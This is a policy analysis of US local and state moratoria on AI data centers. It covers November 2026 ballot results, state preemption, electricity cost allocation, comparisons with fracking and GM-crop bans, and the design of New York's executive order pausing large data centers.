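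Mason, Michigan, ended a 90-day pause after less than five weeks, when it adopted a new zoning district for technology companies. White County, Indiana, used its pause to write unusually detailed rules. Operators may test backup generators only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., must study their water use, and must guarantee nearby homeowners' property values for 20 years.

DeKalb County, outside Atlanta, needed much longer. In July 2025 it adopted a 100-day moratorium after a developer proposed a million-square-foot campus on about 95 acres. The county extended the pause in October and December, eventually to June 2026, while its planners wrote separate standards for five classes of data center. This was more work than requiring a special permit, so the extensions do not show that the county was wasting time. But developers who had planned for a 100-day pause had to wait almost a year.

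Other pauses seem to have ended without leading to new rules. Douglas County, whose March 2025 pause was Georgia's first, and Troup County both adopted 90-day pauses. Troup County was responding to a proposed $9.7 billion campus that would use nearly 600 megawatts. Bommarito found no replacement ordinance in either county, though the search could have missed one.

A lawsuit can end a pause before officials do any work, as it did in Hill County, Texas. Developers have sued several other localities, including Trenton, Ohio, where the warehouse company Prologis filed the suit.

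It is too early to say how these moratoria most often end. Many of those in Bommarito's inventory were still active in April 2026, and those that had ended were mostly short pauses by early adopters. Governments with harder problems or fewer planning staff may take longer to finish.

### What did voters decide in November 2026?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. They favored restrictions or opposed development in 40 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count reported by Mesa. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that opponents of data centers had won 46 of 47 votes, including those held earlier that year.

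Not all of these were votes for a moratorium. Ballotpedia counted a result as favoring tighter controls if voters approved a new restriction or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged development. The measures also may not represent national opinion, since people are most likely to organize a local vote where a project has already angered them. But Gallup also found in March that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area.

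Data centers also mattered in larger races. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat who had campaigned for a statewide pause, won the race for governor of Georgia. At least two dozen local governments in the state had already acted on data centers by April.

In the following week, Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium to the end of June 2027. Boise's mayor proposed a moratorium on November 6, and the city council approved it four days later. The mayor said she was acting because Idaho had no statewide pause.

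Officials have been less united than voters in some places. In October, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6-to-6 vote in the Memphis, Tennessee, city council, which then approved a 135-day pause by 7 to 5. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. In November, its council debated proposed zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the city's planning commission.

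### West Virginia's law against local rules

By contrast, a 2025 West Virginia law, House Bill 2014, exempts state-certified data centers from local zoning, permits and code enforcement, although they must still follow the state building code. As of April 2026, it was the only state law that specifically took away local governments' power to impose moratoria on data centers. Local officials and environmental groups objected, and some legislators have since tried to restore local control.

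At least five other states have already limited local rules on cryptocurrency mines, which also fill large buildings with computers. These laws often forbid towns to treat a mine more strictly than an ordinary data center. Arkansas passed such a law in 2023, and residents complained about noise from the mines. Legislators returned some power to local governments in 2024, but a federal court blocked the changes.

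States can also encourage data centers without overriding local governments. In December 2024 Michigan extended its tax exemptions for large data centers to 2050, for developers who invest at least $250 million and employ at least 30 people. Townships can still refuse to rezone land for these projects, and at least 34 Michigan communities have adopted, proposed or considered a pause since the extension.

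### Who pays for the electricity?

A local pause cannot do much about electricity bills, because a utility spreads its costs over customers in many towns. If the utility builds power plants and lines for a data center that later closes or uses less power than planned, households may have to pay for the unused equipment. In Virginia, Dominion Energy asked for a rate increase of about 15 percent, partly because of growing demand from data centers.

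Michigan's utility regulator has tried to protect utilities' other customers through the contracts that large data centers must sign. Under terms it approved for the utility Consumers Energy, a customer that needs more than 100 megawatts must sign a 15-year contract and pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. It must also provide collateral and pay a fee if it leaves early.

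AEP Ohio, another utility, stopped accepting new requests for large connections in 2023 and resumed in 2025 under revised terms. A pause by a utility can stop projects across its whole service area, including in towns that want them.

Technology companies and the federal government have also made pledges on electricity costs. Customers can rely more on terms like Michigan's than on these pledges, because the regulator can enforce the terms if a data center company changes its plans.

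## Which lessons apply to pauses on AI data centers?

Planners, industry advisers and campaigners have looked to fracking for guidance on data centers. Planners want to know which local rules will last, and developers want to know how to win over hostile towns. Some supporters of pauses also hope to slow AI development, but the older cases give less reason to expect that.

### Will states override local pauses?

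Zwick (August 2026) advises planners to treat data centers as heavy industry and to use the kind of targeted rules that fracking towns developed, because bans make states more likely to step in. The fracking and GM cases only partly support this advice, since several bans survived and some targeted rules did not. According to the American Planning Association (2016), the drilling rules that local governments could adopt also varied greatly from state to state, so a rule that lasted in one state may be illegal in another.

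The advice about heavy industry suits data centers better than it suited drilling. Gas companies had to drill near the gas, which in Denton meant near homes and a high school. A data center can go anywhere with enough land, power and water, so a town can keep it away from houses without banning it.

In *Federalism Will Save the Data Centers*, published by Reason in September 2026, Christian Britschgi doubts that states will help the industry. State legislatures have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, but governors who once courted data centers are now restricting them because they are so unpopular with voters. Texas fits this argument, since its governor paused permits himself.

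The argument depends on data centers staying unpopular. Axios' *Lessons from the fracking fights* cites Pew surveys in which opposition to expanding fracking fell from 60 percent of Americans in 2020 to 51 percent in 2025. Legislatures can also act before most people are paying attention. Many states barred their counties from regulating seeds before any of those counties had done so, and West Virginia passed its data center law before most local pauses began.

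Britschgi thinks the industry has more support in Washington, where officials worry about losing the AI race. The 1996 Telecommunications Act set a precedent by limiting local zoning power over cell towers. A similar law for data centers could cancel local pauses even in states that support them.

### Who will defend a data center?

Schuller argues in *The Data Center Arc Isn't Fracking. It's Worse* that data centers lack the local roots that drilling had. Schuller used to run the Colorado Oil & Gas Association, which won the cases against Longmont and Fort Collins, and now advises companies on such disputes. In Colorado's gas fields, Schuller could call on mineral owners, car dealers and schoolteachers whose families and neighbors had worked in the industry for generations, but Schuller has never met anyone who claims to live in "data center country".

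A 2018 vote in Colorado gives this some support. Voters there decided 57 to 43 percent against Proposition 112, which would have greatly increased the required distance between new wells and buildings. According to Axios, the industry had spent tens of millions of dollars warning them that the measure would damage the economy. Opponents of data centers, by contrast, won 40 of 41 local votes in November 2026, though those places may not be typical.

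Schuller's explanation fits Denton less well. The city had plenty of gas wells, and opponents of its ban raised more than ten times as much money as supporters, but the ban still passed easily. Towns in southern New York, where most owners still held their gas rights, were friendlier to drilling. Local support seems to have depended on who would be paid as well as on how long the industry had been there.

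If so, developers can build some of the support they lack. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause in order to protect one project, which had strong community support according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). But a finished data center employs few people, so developers would have to share the benefits in ways other than jobs, such as lower taxes or payments to residents.

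### Two reasons for a pause

Some people want a pause so that their town or state can deal with higher electricity bills, water use and noise. Others want to slow AI itself because they fear its effects on jobs or safety. Many people want both, and a campaign can attract more supporters by not choosing between them.

The National Law Review's *The Pressure to Build Data Centers—and the Growing Pushback* (2026) gives an older example of opposition that had little to do with a project's local effects. In the 1970s, American companies planned to ship liquefied natural gas from the Soviet Union to Philadelphia. The project failed after Congress blocked financing because of the Soviet government's human rights record. If opposition to data centers is partly about AI itself, quieter cooling fans and fairer electricity rates will satisfy only some opponents.

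New York's and Texas's pauses were mainly about local costs, but a bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is openly about AI. It would pause AI data centers above 20 megawatts until Congress adopts a broad AI law that keeps Americans safe and prosperous. Brookings reports that the bill has gained little support.

That end condition is even vaguer than Maui County's demand that seed companies show "significant benefits" to residents' health. Congress could meet it by passing almost any broad AI law, or could argue about it for decades. Congress would at least control whether the condition was met, but a state that adopted it would depend on federal lawmakers, as California has with its nuclear moratorium since 1976.

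### What could a state learn by waiting?

A state can learn a lot about data centers' local effects without stopping construction. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* counts 148 data centers operating in New York and 398 in Virginia. Officials could measure their noise and water use now, although many are probably much smaller than the ones developers are proposing. When New York paused fracking in 2008, it had no high-volume wells to measure.

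States can also protect other electricity customers without a pause. In July 2026, New Jersey's governor signed a law that creates a separate process for setting data centers' rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release urging New York to do the same.

Companies' plans are harder to find out. Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because researchers can't see company data. In June, The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, and the companies that track the industry had power-use estimates for fewer than half.

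Governor Greg Abbott's audit then required information about each project's owners, finances, water use and effects on its neighbors. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that did not answer could lose access to the grid. By early November, 93 percent had replied. The threat of losing access probably mattered more than the pause. A state could make this kind of disclosure a permanent condition of connecting to the grid. In New York, the governor separately announced new transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements in September, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026).

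A pause is more useful for holding projects back while officials write rules. Without one, developers can rush to get permits under the old rules and then claim a vested right to build. Officials have to weigh this benefit against the cost of delay, which may be large. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that Abbott's audit could cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). It made this forecast in the audit's first week, when nobody knew how long the pause would last.

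Brookings argues that pauses are no substitute for oversight, and that governments must use the time to gather data and make companies more open. The older cases support this. Victoria reviewed the market for GM canola during its pause and then decided, while Oregon let its fracking pause expire without studying anything.

Longer pauses can also create a comparison group, as New York's did for research on fracking and heart attacks. A one-year pause is probably too short for this. Many large data centers take longer than that to plan and build, so states with and without a pause would look much the same when it ended.

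A state would learn much less about AI's dangers by withholding permits for data centers. Researchers find out whether an AI model is dangerous mainly by testing it and studying what happens when people use it. Lawmakers could require companies to test their models and report accidents with or without a pause on new data centers. The better argument for a pause aimed at AI is that it gives lawmakers time to catch up, but a pause can do that only if it slows AI down.

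### Would the computing move elsewhere?

In *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues for statewide or regional pauses. It warns that a city's pause may push a project into a neighboring area with weaker rules, while customers across the region still pay higher bills.

SemiAnalysis found only three projects that local pauses were likely to delay, so there is little evidence so far that pauses have moved many projects. Developers also have alternatives to moving, and they told the American Planning Association that they often rework a rejected plan to make it more acceptable to residents.

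AI Now's point about electricity bills is stronger, particularly in New York and Texas. New York's grid operator covers only that state, and Texas's covers most of Texas, so a statewide pause in either would cover nearly all of the area that shares the costs. Ohio belongs to a grid that includes all or part of a dozen other states, so if it paused data centers, its residents could still pay for power plants and lines that serve data centers elsewhere.

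A state that only wants to avoid local harms doesn't need to worry much when a project moves to another state, but one that wants to slow AI has achieved nothing unless the project is delayed or gets smaller. When drillers left New York for Pennsylvania, New York's gas at least stayed in the ground. AI computing isn't tied to a place in that way, so a company can train a model in Texas and offer it to people in New York. A signal can cross the country and return by fiber-optic cable in less than a tenth of a second.

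A pause in a single state therefore has little effect on the national total unless that state has a large share of the country's planned capacity. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* counted 331 gigawatts of planned data centers in early 2026. Texas had just over 96 gigawatts, or 29 percent. Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, which would be less than 4 percent of the national figure even if they built all of it.

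Suppose a state permanently stopped all its planned data centers, and developers moved four fifths of that capacity to other states. National capacity would fall by about 6 percent if the state were Texas and by less than 1 percent if it were New York. The four-fifths share is an assumption, but stopping New York's data centers would have a small effect whatever the true share.

Even the Texas estimate may be too high, because companies have planned far more data centers than they are working on. Wood Mackenzie considers 43 percent of the planned capacity, or about 142 gigawatts, to be under active development. Plans in states other than Texas total 235 gigawatts. If every site were equally good, states would have to block 57 percent of the planned capacity, nearly twice Texas's share, before developers ran short of sites for their active projects.

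In practice, sites are not equally good, and many of the plans may never be built. Reuters cites a count of just over 150 gigawatts, less than half of Wood Mackenzie's. The same problem affects counts of the gas plants that would power many data centers. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor told Axios, in *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026), that it was "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals companies would build.

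A long halt in Texas could therefore cause a serious delay while developers looked for power elsewhere. But they would have many options, since at least 24 states have a gigawatt or more planned or under construction, according to the count Reuters cites. Slowing AI for long would require several other large states to join Texas, or Congress to act.

### How well designed is New York's order?

New York's executive order combines features of several older measures.

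| Feature | What the order provides | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|
| End condition | The Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings | New York's fracking pause |
| If the study is late | The pause continues | New York's fracking pause |
| Assigned studies | Environmental effects, water withdrawals, grid connections and ways to make developers pay for the grid | Maryland's fracking review |
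| Definition | Data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more | New York's 300,000-gallon limit for fracking |
| Exemptions | Applications already complete, and data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | California's exemption for four reactors |

The order has no expiration date, although people usually call it a one-year pause. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) says developers' applications are on hold "for an indefinite period". Law firms disagree about whether the study has a deadline. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, write that the department must submit it within 12 months, while Foley finds no fixed deadline in the order. On either reading, the pause does not end automatically after a year.

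New York had tried a fixed end date before. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) describes a 2022 law that paused permits for certain fossil-fuel power plants used in cryptocurrency mining. The pause ran until November 2024, and the law required a similar environmental study. That study was due in November 2023 but was still unfinished a month before the pause was to expire, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). A state Senate bill would have extended the pause until a year after the study was complete.

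The data center order avoids that problem but could lead to a delay like the one over fracking, when officials took seven years to finish the review. Developers would then face the uncertainty that Norse Energy complained about. Governor Kathy Hochul can also withdraw the order at any time, as Abbott did in Texas, but she won reelection in November and has less reason to reverse herself quickly.

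The pause ends when the department submits the study, whatever the study finds. Officials would probably need a new order, regulation or law to keep large data centers out after that. In the fracking case, by contrast, the environmental department's findings statement made the ban official.

The officials in charge also seem more likely to propose conditions than a ban, because they are working within an existing case about how to connect large electricity users to the grid. Maryland's agencies started from a similar question about fracking and recommended strict rules.

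The draft plan for the data center review covers the grid, customers' costs, water, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). Environmental groups think the review is too narrow, but readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), a press release from campaigners, exaggerated when it said in October that the draft considered only the grid.

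In November, 24 groups argued more carefully that the draft focuses on grid connections and should give the state's environment and health departments defined roles. readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) summarizes their letter. Campaigners also objected that presenters at the review's only scheduled technical conference assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035 or 2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026).

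The campaigners want New York to follow its fracking review and hold public hearings at this early stage. Fifty-six legislators have also asked for hearings and more time to comment, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). They have a reasonable case, because the health department's involvement changed the outcome of the fracking review. But a broader study would take longer and extend the pause, which many of the campaigners would welcome.

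As Davis Polk points out, the order also leaves out permits that officials have no discretion to refuse, so a developer can still get routine ones, such as coverage under a general permit for water discharges. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes 35 steps that Texas regulators took on data center permits after Abbott's September order, including 11 approvals of similar coverage for stormwater. Abbott's spokesman said that the order stopped approvals but not processing, and that regulators had approved no permits. However, the state later suspended some construction approvals.

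A developer could also try to stay just below 50 megawatts, and Davis Polk suggests that its clients consider this. Companies similarly tried to get around New York's fracking ban by proposing to use propane or carbon dioxide instead of water. The data center order is harder to get around in one respect, because it counts neighboring sites together, so a developer can't simply split a campus in two. Officials can also require applicants to state in writing whether a project involves a data center.

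DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order is stricter about projects already under construction than the legislature's unsigned bill, which would exempt them. The order exempts a project only if the state had ruled its permit application complete before the pause began. A developer who had started building but still needed a state permit could have to stop and wait, and might have a stronger claim to vested rights than most developers.

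### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

International competition matters more for AI than it did for fracking or GM crops. Brookings reports that members of both parties in Congress oppose slowing data centers because they fear falling behind China. Federal officials therefore have a stronger reason to override states than they had when New York banned fracking. Competition also limits what a national pause could achieve, since companies could move some of their computing abroad.

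The data center industry is also changing much faster. New York could spend seven years studying fracking because the gas would still be there afterward. But Axios reports that planned gas power for on-site use by data centers roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, so a study that began in January could have been out of date by July. A condition tied to one technology can outlast the problem it was meant to solve. California still requires a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste, although dry casks long ago solved the storage shortage the state described in court. New York's officials could reduce this risk by setting limits on noise, water use and costs that apply to any design.

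Ownership is also more concentrated in AI data centers than it was in fracking. Thousands of landowners stood to gain from fracking, and some of the drillers were small companies like Norse that could not easily leave. A few very large technology companies account for much of the demand for AI data centers, and they can wait or build elsewhere. They can also offer towns more money, so a state that wants better terms may have more to gain from bargaining than New York had with its drillers.

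Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* objects that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth. This could happen if a shortage of computing made existing data centers more valuable, because the largest companies already own or rent many of them. The objection applies mainly to a national pause. A pause in New York alone would not create much of a shortage, since companies could build almost all of that capacity in other states.
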